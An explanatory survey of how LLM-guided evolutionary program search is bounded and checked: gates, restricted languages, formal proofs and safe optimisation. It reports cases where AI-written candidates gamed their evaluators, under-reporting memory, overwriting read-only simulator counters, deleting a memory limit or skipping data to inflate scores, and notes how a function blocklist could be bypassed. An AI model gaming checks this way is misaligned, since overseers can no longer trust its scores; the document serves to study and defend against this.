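# Safety envelopes and formal verification for self-improving evolutionary systems

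## How evolutionary systems improve programs, and what can be checked before they run

Evolutionary program search improves software by trial and selection. A system keeps a collection of programs that all attempt the same task, makes altered copies of the better ones, measures how well each copy does, and builds the next round from the best. Early systems altered programs at random. Since about 2023, the best-known systems have used a large language model (LLM) to make the changes.

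A long run can produce a million programs, and people read a handful at most. Many of the programs don't work, and some work badly in ways that a good score hides. So before running a program, designers try to determine whether it will stop, whether it will stay within its memory allowance, whether its answer will have the right form and, most ambitiously, whether the answer will be correct. Some versions of these questions can be answered in milliseconds, but mathematicians proved before electronic computers existed that no general method can answer others.

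### One turn of the loop

The *outer loop* is the process that proposes, checks, scores and selects programs. Each program or program edit it proposes is a *candidate*, and the set of all candidates it can propose is its *strategy space*.

A cache, for example, is a small, fast store that holds copies of items from a larger, slower one. When it is full, an eviction rule decides which item to remove to make room for a new one. The textbook rule removes the item that has gone longest without a request. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly more sophisticated rule, found by evolutionary search, that scores every item and evicts the one with the lowest score. If *t* is the time since an item was last requested, the score is −6*t* for items among the newest tenth of the cache and −*t* for all others. If an old item has been idle for 50 seconds and a new one for 10,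 the textbook rule evicts the old item. The evolved rule scores them −50 and −60, so it evicts the new one. The rationale is that an item not requested again soon after it arrives was probably needed only once.

To get from the first rule to the second, a search could select parents from its stored programs, with better odds for short, high-scoring ones, and then vary them. A random mutation might change the 6 to a 4 or swap a plus sign for a minus. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which selects parents this way but uses a language model to vary them. FunSearch puts two parents into a prompt, with the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, and adds the opening line of a version 2. The model then writes the rest. Two parents worked better than one, and more than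 two added little.

The loop then checks the new program before running it. The simplest check confirms that the text is a valid program and calls only permitted functions. If the candidate passes, the loop runs it. For a cache rule, this means replaying a recorded sequence of requests through a simulated cache. The score is the share of requests that the cache could serve, perhaps averaged over several recordings. The loop then keeps or drops the program. FunSearch drops any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns invalid output, and stores the rest as possible parents.

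A search that always builds new programs from its best one soon has a population of near-copies. FunSearch therefore stores its programs in separate "islands" that evolve independently. From time to time, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from one of the surviving islands.

### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the program that writes the programs

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in an *n*-dimensional grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, in which no three points lie in a line. The problem is to find the largest such set. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found one with 512 points, larger than any then known. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed program skeleton that adds points one at a time, and the search rewrote only the function that decides which point to try next. Their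 experiments drew on the order of a million samples from the language model.

Anyone can verify the result without trusting the evolved function, by checking the 512 points for lines. An eviction rule, however, makes decisions about future requests that no one has recorded yet, so a user who wants assurance about those decisions has to get it by examining the rule itself.

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 and works on entire codebases. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a scheduling rule the system found had been recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity for over a year. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming chip, which had to pass verification that the circuit still computed the same function, in addition to scoring well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes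 the design as a population of programs, a generator that mutates them and an evaluator that the user usually supplies. It also lists later open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

By late 2026, evolutionary systems are ordinary engineering tools at Google and productive research tools elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the system's launch, describes it as a core component of the company's infrastructure and credits it with finding better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. In October, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reported evolved circuits that beat the state of the art on both main measures of circuit efficiency in seven of eight tasks.

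In all of these cases, the search improves programs but does not change how it searches. FunSearch's language model, selection rule and evaluator stayed fixed throughout a run. Finding a better eviction rule does not make the next one easier to find. Letting the search edit its prompts, its selection rule or the code of the agent that writes the candidates is different, because those changes might make later improvements easier to find.

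AlphaEvolve is somewhere between the two. It sped up one computational routine in Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore helped improve its own underlying models, but the effect was small and indirect, and human engineers were involved at several points. Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, makes the same distinction, arguing that repeated optimisation does not by itself amount to recursive improvement. Wen finds that systems have improved the way they produce later updates only in limited settings, and that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement. The distinction matters for designing checks because a system that can edit its own search process may also be able to edit the checks.

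### Envelopes, gates and specifications

The term "safety envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and structural loads that the design can handle. Test pilots also use "flight envelope" more narrowly, for the part of that range that test flights have demonstrated. In modern fly-by-wire airliners, a computer relays the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and blocks those that would push the aircraft past its limits. This blocking is called envelope protection.

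The *safety envelope* of an evolutionary system is the bounded part of strategy space, or of behaviour, that the system may use. A designer can bound the strategies by restricting a cache rule to arithmetic on a few recorded numbers. The designer can also bound behaviour without restricting the rule's text, for instance by requiring that the cache never hold more than its stated capacity. Many systems bound both.

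A *gate* is a point in the loop where a candidate must pass a check before it runs, or before the system adopts it. The gate checks the candidate against a *specification*, a precise statement of the property it must have. A specification for the cache rule could require that, for every possible state of a non-empty cache, the rule halts and names one item currently in the cache. This specification does not cover quality, so a rule that always evicts the most popular item would satisfy it. The system relies on the score to reject that rule.

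### Tests and proofs

There are two ways to check whether a rule meets such a specification. The first is to test it by running it on particular inputs and looking at what happens. A test may cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For example, if a cache holds a thousand items, each with two 32-bit timestamps, the timestamps alone can take 2^64,000 combinations of values. Replaying a million requests visits about a million of them.

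A proof is based on the text of the program and covers every input at once. In the evolved cache rule, the surrounding code scores only the items that are in the cache. A finite, non-empty list of numbers has a lowest member, so the item the rule picks is in the cache. This holds for all 2^64,000 combinations and for caches of any size. The proof also assumes that no score is "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic that results from operations such as dividing zero by zero and is neither higher nor lower than anything else. The rule above cannot produce this value from ordinary timestamps, but a mutated version with a division in it might, and the proof would then need another step.

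Testing can miss errors that a proof requirement would catch. Dwivedula and colleagues had a coding agent write ten cache rules with free access to the surrounding code. One contained a double free, an error in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice and may then crash or corrupt its data. Their tests never triggered it. No valid proof of memory safety could exist for that rule, so a gate that required one would have rejected it.

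Gu and colleagues note that directly testing a quantum circuit can require either a classical simulation that uses exponential resources or a large quantum computer that nobody has yet built. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a search that proceeds without such tests. Teams of language-model agents write quantum programs and prove both that they are correct and what resources they need to run. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them line by line. The search improved on earlier baselines by a factor of 290 for quantum arithmetic and 11 for simulations relevant to fusion. Because the proofs also establish resource use, they do much of the evaluator's work as well as the gate's.

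### What no checker can do

No checker can give the right verdict for every program and every specification, even if the only property it checks is whether a program stops. In a paper published in 1937, Alan Turing showed that no procedure H can solve the *halting problem*, which is to take the text of any program P and any input x, always finish, and correctly answer whether P would finish on x.

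The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program H correctly predicts whether any given program finishes on any given input. Then we can write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to predict whether P would finish if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "finishes", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

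*Rice's theorem*, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which inputs the program halts for and what it returns for them. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it but not others. The theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

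A perfect checker for eviction rules would solve the halting problem. Given any program P and input x, we can build an eviction rule that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then applies the textbook rule. If P finishes on x, this new rule meets the cache specification. If P does not finish, the new rule never names an item to evict and so violates the specification. Checking this rule would therefore determine whether P finishes on x.

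Neither theorem prevents programmers from proving that a particular program halts, and they often do. The theorems also don't apply to properties of a program's text, such as "contains no loops", which a checker can determine by reading it. Whether a program finishes on a given input within 10,000 steps is decidable too, by running it for that many steps. In principle, endless loops can also be detected on real computers, because memory is finite and the loop must eventually repeat an earlier state. This is impractical as a general test, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states.

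### Sound checkers, complete checkers and three ways out

Since a perfect checker is impossible in general, it matters which mistakes a checker makes. A checker is *sound* for a property if it never accepts a program that lacks the property, and *complete* if it never rejects a program that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Rice's theorem means that no checker that always reaches a verdict can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial semantic property of programs in a general-purpose language.

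Two checkers for the property "halts on every input" illustrate soundness and completeness. The first rejects any program that contains recursion (a function calling itself) or a loop without a fixed limit on its repetitions, and accepts the rest. It is sound as long as the basic operations halt, but it is not complete, because many loops without a fixed limit also halt. The second checker runs the program on a thousand inputs and rejects it if any run lasts longer than a minute. It is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts programs that hang only on untested inputs and rejects slow programs that would have finished in two minutes. It may still be useful as a filter, but it cannot support a guarantee.

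Designers work around the theorems in three ways, often in combination. They can restrict the language so that every program in it has the property, as Dwivedula and colleagues do with a small language that has no recursion or unbounded loops. They can keep a general-purpose language and accept *false rejections*, the refusal of programs that do have the property. Or they can require each candidate to come with a *certificate*, which is evidence such as a proof. Whoever proposes the candidate then has the hard work of finding the evidence, and the gate only has to check it, which is mechanical. Certificates do not eliminate false rejections, because the gate still rejects a good program if its proposer failed to find a proof.

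An evolutionary loop can tolerate false rejections better than most software projects can. A programmer may lose an afternoon when a compiler refuses a correct program, but a gate that refuses a correct candidate wastes only the model time used to generate it, which was about 30 seconds in the search described in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A false acceptance is worse, because the faulty program can become a parent. This difference is a fairly strong reason to keep soundness and give up completeness, provided the rejections do not all fall on the same promising kind of program.

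### Where the checks sit, and why the cheap ones come first

Different checks belong at different points. Before a candidate runs, the gate can establish whether its text is well formed and stays inside a restricted language. Time and memory limits apply during the run. Checks on the output must wait until it exists and should come before scoring. A long proof may be worth attempting only for the few candidates that someone wants to deploy, in which case it belongs just before adoption.

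Poudel and colleagues show why the output check has to come before scoring. Their candidate programs decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard, with the goal of keeping answers accurate while using less memory. One mutation deleted the step that trimmed the list of items to keep, so the candidate kept everything and received an artificially high score. Poudel and colleagues then tightened the conditions on the output, and they now treat any candidate that violates them as invalid, whatever its score would have been.

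When the designer can choose the order of the checks, the best order is the one that takes the least time on average. Suppose checks 1 and 2 take *c*₁ and *c*₂ seconds and reject fractions *r*₁ and *r*₂ of candidates, independently of each other. Running check 1 first takes an average of *c*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*c*₂ seconds per candidate. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that the check with the smaller *c*/*r*, the average time per rejection, should go first. As long as every survivor has to pass both checks, the order affects only the time spent, not which candidates survive.

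The search by Poudel and colleagues runs a syntax check, then a short benchmark test of 60 to 90 seconds, then a longer one of 300 to 450 seconds. Only about 12% of generated programs pass the short test. Using the midpoint of each range, testing a hundred candidates takes about 12,000 seconds, compared with 37,500 if all of them went straight to the long test. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) describes a gate that uses only low-compute checks. It runs four tests on the program's text, then a syntax and import check, before the system loads a model onto a graphics processor.

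Quick checks can also misdirect a search. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for error-correcting codes for quantum computers. A two-second screen rejected about 30% of mutants, an estimate of code quality took another 30 to 60 seconds, and exact verification took about ten minutes per code. The first three campaigns relied on the estimate inside the loop. For the last two, the researchers added exact verification so that selection would reward codes that were actually good. They also suspect that the two-second screen may have biased the whole search, because it tested each mutant at only two sizes, both with a dimension divisible by three, and so may have favoured designs that suit such sizes. Every evolved design failed at two of the larger sizes they tried, 16 by 9 and 18 by 8. The corresponding dimension is divisible by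 three in the second size (18) but not in the first (16), so the screen can explain at most part of the failure.

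## Choosing which parts of a program the search may change

Designers can often exclude bad candidates from the strategy space, which is better than relying on a gate to reject them after the search has produced them. If an evolved cache rule has no command for releasing memory, it cannot release the same memory twice, and the gate needs no test for that error. Engineers call such a program safe *by construction*.

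The restriction also excludes good programs. Because the search can't write them, they leave no record, unlike good candidates that a gate rejects. The only way to learn how much a boundary worsens the results is to run searches with different boundaries and compare them, as Dwivedula and colleagues have done for cache rules and cloud scheduling.

### Marked regions of a file

The simplest boundary is a pair of comment lines. An AlphaEvolve user puts one above and one below the code that may change. The rest of the file becomes a fixed skeleton that calls the evolved part and scores it. To propose a change, the language model copies a passage of the current code and writes its replacement. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines across a whole file.

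Where the markers are placed determines what the search can discover. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, a guide for AlphaEvolve customers, gives the example of a program that fits a statistical model to data. The search can replace the algorithm if the markers surround the whole fitting routine. If they surround only the step that transforms the input variables, the model stays linear and the search looks for better transformations.

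In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source evolutionary systems on ten problems in computer systems research. They found that candidates exploited loopholes in the scoring more often, and more subtly, when the model could rewrite whole files. In a task to assign AI models to graphics processors, one rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and carried on with no limit. In a task to plan how to copy data between clouds, the search should have changed only the route-finding function, but one rewritten file skipped some of the data and so cut the apparent cost by 90%. Neither edit is possible if the memory limit and the copying code are outside the markers.

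Markers don't help when the loophole is in the decision the search is supposed to improve. In a third task, the search had to balance load among the specialist sub-networks ("experts") of a language model. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues had to add a requirement that every expert receive at least one copy.

Markers also restrict only the text of a program, and code inside them can still affect things outside them when it runs. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* therefore tells users to inspect each candidate's syntax tree, the structured form of its text, before compiling it, and to reject the candidate if it uses restricted functions such as "eval", "exec", "getattr" or "setattr". These functions can run arbitrary text as code or reach into other objects by name. This check helps, but it catches only the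 functions on its list. A Python candidate could import the module that holds the memory limit and assign the limit a new value with an equals sign, using none of those four functions. The risk is greater for agents that can rewrite their own evaluators, which a later section covers.

Software can also place the markers. In a case study in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), an automated formatter put one editable region around a map-partitioning algorithm and its helper routines. It correctly left the data loading, the metrics and the driver program outside. A designer using such a formatter should still check its output, because a misplaced marker could let every later candidate change the scoring code.

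### Grammars and types

A *grammar* specifies which forms a program's code may take, anywhere in the file. The idea comes from genetic programming, an older family of methods that stores each program as a tree and mutates it by replacing branches. In the grammar-guided version, every replacement must follow the grammar's rules.

Here is a small grammar for cache rules. In it, *t* is the time since an item was last requested, and *p* is the share of cached items that arrived before it, so *p* > 0.9 selects roughly the newest tenth.

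```
Score → Num
Num   → t | p | constant | Num + Num | Num × Num
        | if Cond then Num else Num
Cond  → Num > Num
```

The evolved rule from the previous section, "if *p* > 0.9 then −6 × *t* else −1 × *t*", fits this grammar. A mutation picks a branch of the tree and replaces it with a new one grown from the same symbol. It could replace "−6 × *t*" with "−6 × *t* × *t*", because both are of the kind Num. The new rule would penalise idle newcomers much more steeply, and its score would show whether that helps.

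The grammar forbids replacing the condition "*p* > 0.9" with plain "*t*", because *t* is a Num and that position needs a Cond. Python would accept the result, "if *t* then …", but it treats every non-zero number as true, so the rule would apply the newcomer's penalty to nearly every item. No series of mutations can produce a loop or a command that deletes something, since no line of the grammar contains one. This follows by induction, because the starting program conforms to the grammar and each mutation turns one conforming program into another.

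Leaving out division also removes the most obvious source of "not a number" scores, but others remain. A formula that multiplies forty large timestamps together can overflow to infinity, and infinity minus infinity is not a number. Capping the size of formulas and constants would prevent this.

*Strongly typed* genetic programming achieves the same effect by giving each operation fixed input and output types. The "greater than" operation takes two numbers and returns a truth value, and "if" requires a truth value as its first input. For the small language above, types and grammar forbid the same programs. *Data types as a more ergonomic frontend for Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (2022) traces several extensions of both. One adds refined types, such as "a number other than zero", which would make it safe to allow division again. Another, grammatical evolution, stores each program as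 a string of numbers and uses the grammar to translate it. The grammar above gives six options for Num, so the number 15 could select option 3 (the remainder when 15 is divided by 6), which is "Num + Num" if the count starts from zero. Mutations can change the numbers freely because the translation only applies the grammar's rules.

Choosing a grammar is harder than enforcing one. Suppose a formula can use *k* different inputs and *b* different two-input operators. If *N*(*d*) is the number of formulas with at most *d* levels of operators, then *N*(0) = *k* and *N*(*d* + 1) = *k* + *b* × *N*(*d*)². With three inputs and two operators, there are about 1.6 million formulas of up to three levels. Adding one input and one operator raises that to about 198 million. One remedy, described in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021), is to write a small grammar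 for each data type and a main grammar for the program's overall structure.

A grammar can also be too small to contain the solution, as Li and Polgreen (2023) point out in *Genetic Algorithms for Searching a Matrix of Metagrammars for Synthesis*. Without the "if" line, the cache grammar could produce only sums and products of *t*, *p* and constants. No such formula can jump abruptly at *p* = 0.9, so the search could not find the evolved rule. *Gradient Descent over Metagrammars for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) adds that a small grammar may contain a solution only in an unmanageably long form, and that choosing a good grammar typically takes an expert in the problem.

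The grammar also affects what can later be proved. In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) evolved conditions on the inputs of control software, such as limits on a satellite's measured speed, under which the software would meet a given requirement. They then used a model checker, a program that examines all possible behaviours, to try to prove that each condition was sufficient. Their grammar allowed arithmetic on several inputs at once, and the search found a provable condition in 31 of 32 cases. A decision-tree method that could only compare one input with a constant found one in 26 cases, and random search found one in 22.

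The richer grammar helped, but for the satellite's attitude controller, the evolved conditions closest to the engineers' own were too complex for the model checker to confirm or refute. Gaaloul and colleagues had to accept simpler, less informative conditions to get a proof. A designer who plans to prove properties of the winning program therefore has a reason to keep the grammar small enough for the prover, even when the search could handle a larger one.

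### A function with one narrow job

A designer can also fix everything except one function and choose what that function may decide. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres works this way. The scheduler first determines which machines can run a job. The evolved function then scores each of these machines based on the job's processor and memory needs and the machine's free capacity, and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score.

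Even a bad function cannot send a job to a machine that lacks room for it, so Google DeepMind calls the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". This guarantees little beyond the job fitting on the machine, and does not ensure that the function returns a number. The published formula divides a memory ratio by a processor ratio, so a job that requested no processor time would cause a division by zero unless the surrounding code handled it.

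The same approach works for many other tasks, and Dwivedula and colleagues built their system, Vulcan, around two kinds of function. A VALUE function reads the state of a system and returns one number, such as how much unacknowledged data a network connection may have in transit. A RANK function, such as the evolved cache rule, scores each of many objects, and trusted code sorts them and acts on the result.

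In the first version of their paper, from December 2025, they examined all 660 papers from five years of two leading systems conferences to see how often these forms apply. A pipeline that relied partly on language models identified 234 resource-management tasks and matched 229 of them to one of the two forms. That high share may be generous, since matching a task to a form on paper is easier than building a good policy for it.

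### What free editing produced

Vulcan's design responds to an experiment in which Dwivedula and colleagues set no such boundary. They connected a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to a cache simulator and had it write complete eviction rules, including the code that stores each rule's records. Each rule must report how many bytes it stores per item, so that the simulator can count them against the cache's memory. All fifty rules from a simple evolutionary loop under-reported this number, giving 16 bytes when they used up to 40, and part of their measured advantage came from the extra memory.

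They then repeated the experiment with Claude Code, an agent that can read the simulator's source code, run commands and test its own drafts. Each rule took 11 to 28 minutes and about two million tokens. These rules performed much better, and none exploited the memory loophole. But four of the ten, including the best performer, overwrote counters that the simulator treats as read-only.

The second-best rule contained the double free mentioned in the previous section. The simulator can remove either an item chosen by the rule or a particular item by name. The bug was in the code for removal by name, which the tests never ran. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but the tests would still miss any mistake in code they never run.

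Dwivedula and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, allowing only very narrow edits. There were no safety violations and almost no gain over LRU ("least recently used"), the textbook rule.

### Listeners and the Anvil language

Vulcan is a compromise in which developers write the code that gathers data, triggers decisions and carries them out, while the language model writes the RANK or VALUE function. The function cannot keep records between calls, but good policies often depend on history. Vulcan therefore supplies *listeners*, trusted modules that record a signal over time and answer queries about it, such as what its moving average or highest value so far is. The model chooses which listeners to attach but does not write them.

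In the cache rule above, one listener tracks when every item arrived, so the evolved function only has to query whether an item is in the newest tenth. Developers check each listener once and can then reuse it across tasks.

The model writes its function in Anvil, a small language based on C++. Anvil is safe because it has only numbers, arithmetic, conditions, loops with a fixed limit and built-in mathematical functions.

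| Anvil excludes | With it, a program could | Property secured |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and arrays | Read or write outside its own data, use memory after releasing it, or release it twice | Memory safety |
| Requests for new memory, and data that persists between calls | Accumulate memory until none is left, or corrupt its own records | No memory leaks |
| Recursion, and loops without a fixed limit | Run forever | Termination |

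The exclusions also prevent the other faults from the free-editing experiment, because a program can overwrite a simulator's counter only if it has a pointer to the counter or a function that changes it, and can under-report its records only if it has records of its own.

A language model can still write a pointer, but Anvil's parser rejects the text before anything compiles. This boundary is therefore a gate with a simple specification. Rice's theorem does not limit this check, because the parser examines only the program's text. If the program passes, Anvil translates it into ordinary C in under a second, and the program runs with no further overhead.

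Anvil programs can call outside functions, including the listeners, so the safety guarantee holds only if those functions are safe. The trusted base therefore includes roughly 3,500 lines of Vulcan's library, another 3,500 lines of Anvil, a C compiler and any code the developer wrote for the task.

The properties in the table are also weaker than they may sound. Three nested loops of a million steps each would terminate, but only after 10¹⁸ steps, so Anvil programs still need a time limit. "No memory leaks" only rules out endless growth. The model sets how much history some listeners keep, so a candidate could request an enormous amount at the start without violating the property.

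### What the boundary cost

The clearest gain came in cloud scheduling. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, for as little as an eleventh of the normal price, but may take them back at any moment. For a job with a deadline, the scheduler must repeatedly decide whether to use a spot machine, pay full price or wait. Dwivedula and colleagues ran 100 rounds of search and tested the best VALUE function on 21,600 simulated jobs. They measured savings relative to a simple rule that uses spot machines whenever they are available and full-price machines only when waiting longer would risk missing the deadline.

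The evolved function saved $7.12 per job, 4.9 times as much as the best manual scheduler and 1.7 times as much as a free search with the same number of rounds, which saved about $4.31. The manual scheduler in effect treats spot machines as always unreliable, while the evolved function adapts to how scarce or plentiful they have been lately. It can do this only because of its listeners, and without them it saved well under half as much.

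The restricted search beat the free one, even though the free search could in principle have written the same scheduler. The best program in a larger space is always at least as good as the best in a smaller space inside it, but a search of 100 rounds tests only a tiny part of either. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that the free search had to explore the whole implementation, while Vulcan used its rounds on the decision itself. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility.

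In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) provide evidence that a wider search space can improve results. They compared an elaborate evolutionary system with two very simple ones on nine mathematical problems. On a Fourier analysis problem where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three systems also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. All three systems then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

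I read these results as compatible.

Gideoni and colleagues widened the search space in a way that added better solutions. But letting the search edit a scheduler freely mostly adds new ways to manage data and memory, which have little to do with deciding when to rent a spot machine.

Restricting the search did reduce savings in a harder version of the scheduling task, where the scheduler could also move a job between regions with different prices but could see spot availability only in its current region. This task fitted neither of Vulcan's forms, so Dwivedula and colleagues split it into a VALUE function that decided whether to move and a RANK function that chose the destination. The resulting scheduler saved about 7% less than one found by unrestricted search and beat a manual scheduler in four of six scenarios. The split may explain some of the gap, because the VALUE function cannot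 base its decision on whether an attractive destination exists.

The cache results are more modest. Across 32 combinations of workload, cache size and item size, Vulcan's rules beat all nine established algorithms on only two, and ranked in the top three on 13. This broader test is a useful corrective to the first version of the paper, which reported gains of up to 69% on a set of ten. Beating all nine is hard, though, because a different algorithm tends to win each time. The evolved rules also took about 13 times as long to run as LRU on average. These results don't show how much the boundary reduced performance, because the comparison on these 32 combinations did not include free search.

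The developer wrote only 62 to 104 lines of fixed code for each task. All 32 cache searches used the same 74 lines and together cost $272 in model fees.

### Setting the boundary

These experiments suggest a procedure, though no one has tested it as a whole.

1. List the failures that must never happen and, for each, the construct a program would need to cause it. Exclude that construct if the task can do without it.
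2. Put the scoring code, data loading and resource limits outside the editable part, along with any code that carries out decisions.
3. Reduce the decision to the simplest output that still expresses it, such as a number, a ranking or a choice from a short list.
4. Be generous with inputs. Read-only access to history adds little risk, and in the scheduling task it more than doubled the savings.
5. Write the best known human solution inside the boundary. If it doesn't fit, the boundary is probably too narrow.
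6. Run a free search with the same budget in an isolated environment, and check its best programs for violations before comparing scores. The remaining gap is an estimate of what the boundary costs.

Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small, confined edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also advise removing any code the search does not need before allowing full rewrites.

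A sudden, implausible jump in the score, like the 90% fall in copying costs, suggests that the boundary is too wide. So do high-scoring candidates that differ from their parents mainly in how they store or report data. Wasted effort is a less obvious sign. When Cheng and colleagues exposed a simulator's internals in the data-copying task, the model used its rounds to adjust irrelevant details.

The editable part of a program is probably too small if successive candidates differ only in their constants. Google Cloud's guide gives the example of a search limited to linear models with one parameter, which an ordinary grid search could handle. The editable part may also be too small if quite different search methods all stop at the same score, as they did at 0.3521 in the Fourier problem, although that score could instead be the true optimum.

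A plateau in a single run is harder to interpret. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* advises pausing to revise the problem description or the penalties if no clear trend appears after about 1,550 evaluations. But the starting program can also cause a plateau. On a task that reorders database tables, Cheng and colleagues started every island from the same strong program, and the score never passed 0.74. With structurally different starting programs and the same boundary, it reached 0.7755. Changing the starting programs takes little work and doesn't reduce safety, so it makes sense to try that before widening the boundary.

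## Staying inside safe limits that are not known in advance

A designer can stop an evolved cache rule from releasing memory because the commands that do so are known in advance. Tuning the controller of a real drone is harder. The program stays the same, and each candidate is a short list of numbers that set, for example, how strongly the motors respond to a tilt. Some lists make the drone unstable, but a designer can't tell which ones from the numbers alone because that depends on the drone. The obvious way to find out is to fly the drone with each list, which risks a crash.

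A crash in a simulator does no harm, but simulators leave things out, and some tasks have no good simulator. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) discusses the electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where a poor choice of electrodes can cause pain and set back recovery. Evaluating a candidate in such a task can itself cause harm, so the gate has to screen each candidate before anyone has measured it.

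### Penalising bad settings and avoiding them

In ordinary constraint handling, a search runs each candidate and then lowers the score of any that break a limit, or discards them. FunSearch treats programs that run out of time this way. A search can do this thousands of times, and the failures help show where the limit is.

*Safe optimisation* tries to avoid evaluating such candidates at all. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, give each run a *safety budget*, the number of unsafe evaluations it may make before it has to stop. The budget is zero when candidates are tested on a patient. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024) point out in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* that for a robot, it may be the number of spare robots in the laboratory.

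A search that is allowed no unsafe trials needs at least one setting already known to be safe, called a *safe seed*, and some reason to expect similar settings to behave similarly. Program code rarely offers such a reason, since changing a single character can turn a working program into an endless loop. These methods are therefore better for tuning the numbers in a program than for changing its code. A designer could evolve the code in simulation and then tune its constants on the real machine.

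### How far one safe test reaches

Suppose a machine has one adjustable setting and a vibration reading that must not exceed 10. The engineers have tested one setting, which gave a reading of 7, and they know the reading changes by at most 2 for each unit they move the setting. This maximum rate is called a *Lipschitz constant*. Moving the setting by *d* units can raise the reading to at most 7 + 2*d*, which stays within the limit if *d* is at most 1.5. In general, the safe distance is the remaining margin divided by the maximum rate.

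The search may now test anything within 1.5 units. If the setting 1.5 units up gives a reading of 8, the margin is 2, so another unit is safe and the region extends to 2.5. If the reading there is 6, the region extends to 3.5. The steps get shorter as the readings approach the limit, and the search cannot cross unsafe settings to reach a better region. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the search will find the best setting it can reach safely from its seeds.

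This rule is a sound checker if the rate is right, but it is not complete, because it rejects a setting two units away even if the true reading there is 5. If the rate is wrong, the rule is not sound either. For example, if the true rate is 4, a setting 1.5 units away can have a reading of 7 + 6 = 13.

Noise and a changing environment add to the error. Each row in this table includes the problems from the rows above it and adds one more.

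| Source of error | Safe distance from the tested setting | Highest possible reading at 1.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| None: the rate is at most 2 and the reading is exact | 1.5 units | 10 |
| The measurement may be 1 too low | 1 unit | 11 |
| The reading may have drifted up by 0.5 since the test | 0.75 units | 11.5 |
| The true rate is 4 | 0.375 units | 14.5 |

Together, these allowances leave a quarter of the original distance, and larger ones may prevent the search from moving at all. Drift is harder to handle than random noise, because noise averages out over repeated tests while drift can keep accumulating. In this example, once the reading could have drifted by more than 2, even the tested setting might be unsafe.

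### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced, combines this rule with a statistical model called a Gaussian process. The model predicts the reading at every setting and gives each prediction a range, which is narrow near tested settings and wide far from them. In the original version, a single quantity is both the score and the safety measure, and it has to stay above a threshold. Each round has four steps:

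1. Compute the model's range for every setting on a grid.
2. For each setting already certified as safe, take the pessimistic end of its range and use the maximum rate to certify its neighbours.
3. Within the certified region, find the settings that might be the best and the settings that might allow the region to grow.
4. Test whichever of these has the widest range, and update the model with the result.

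The search has to use some of its tests to expand the region certified as safe, even though settings at the edge often score poorly. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler algorithm that always tests the most promising setting in that region. Across 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each, the simpler algorithm did worse on average because it sometimes skipped poor settings at the edge that would have led to better ones.

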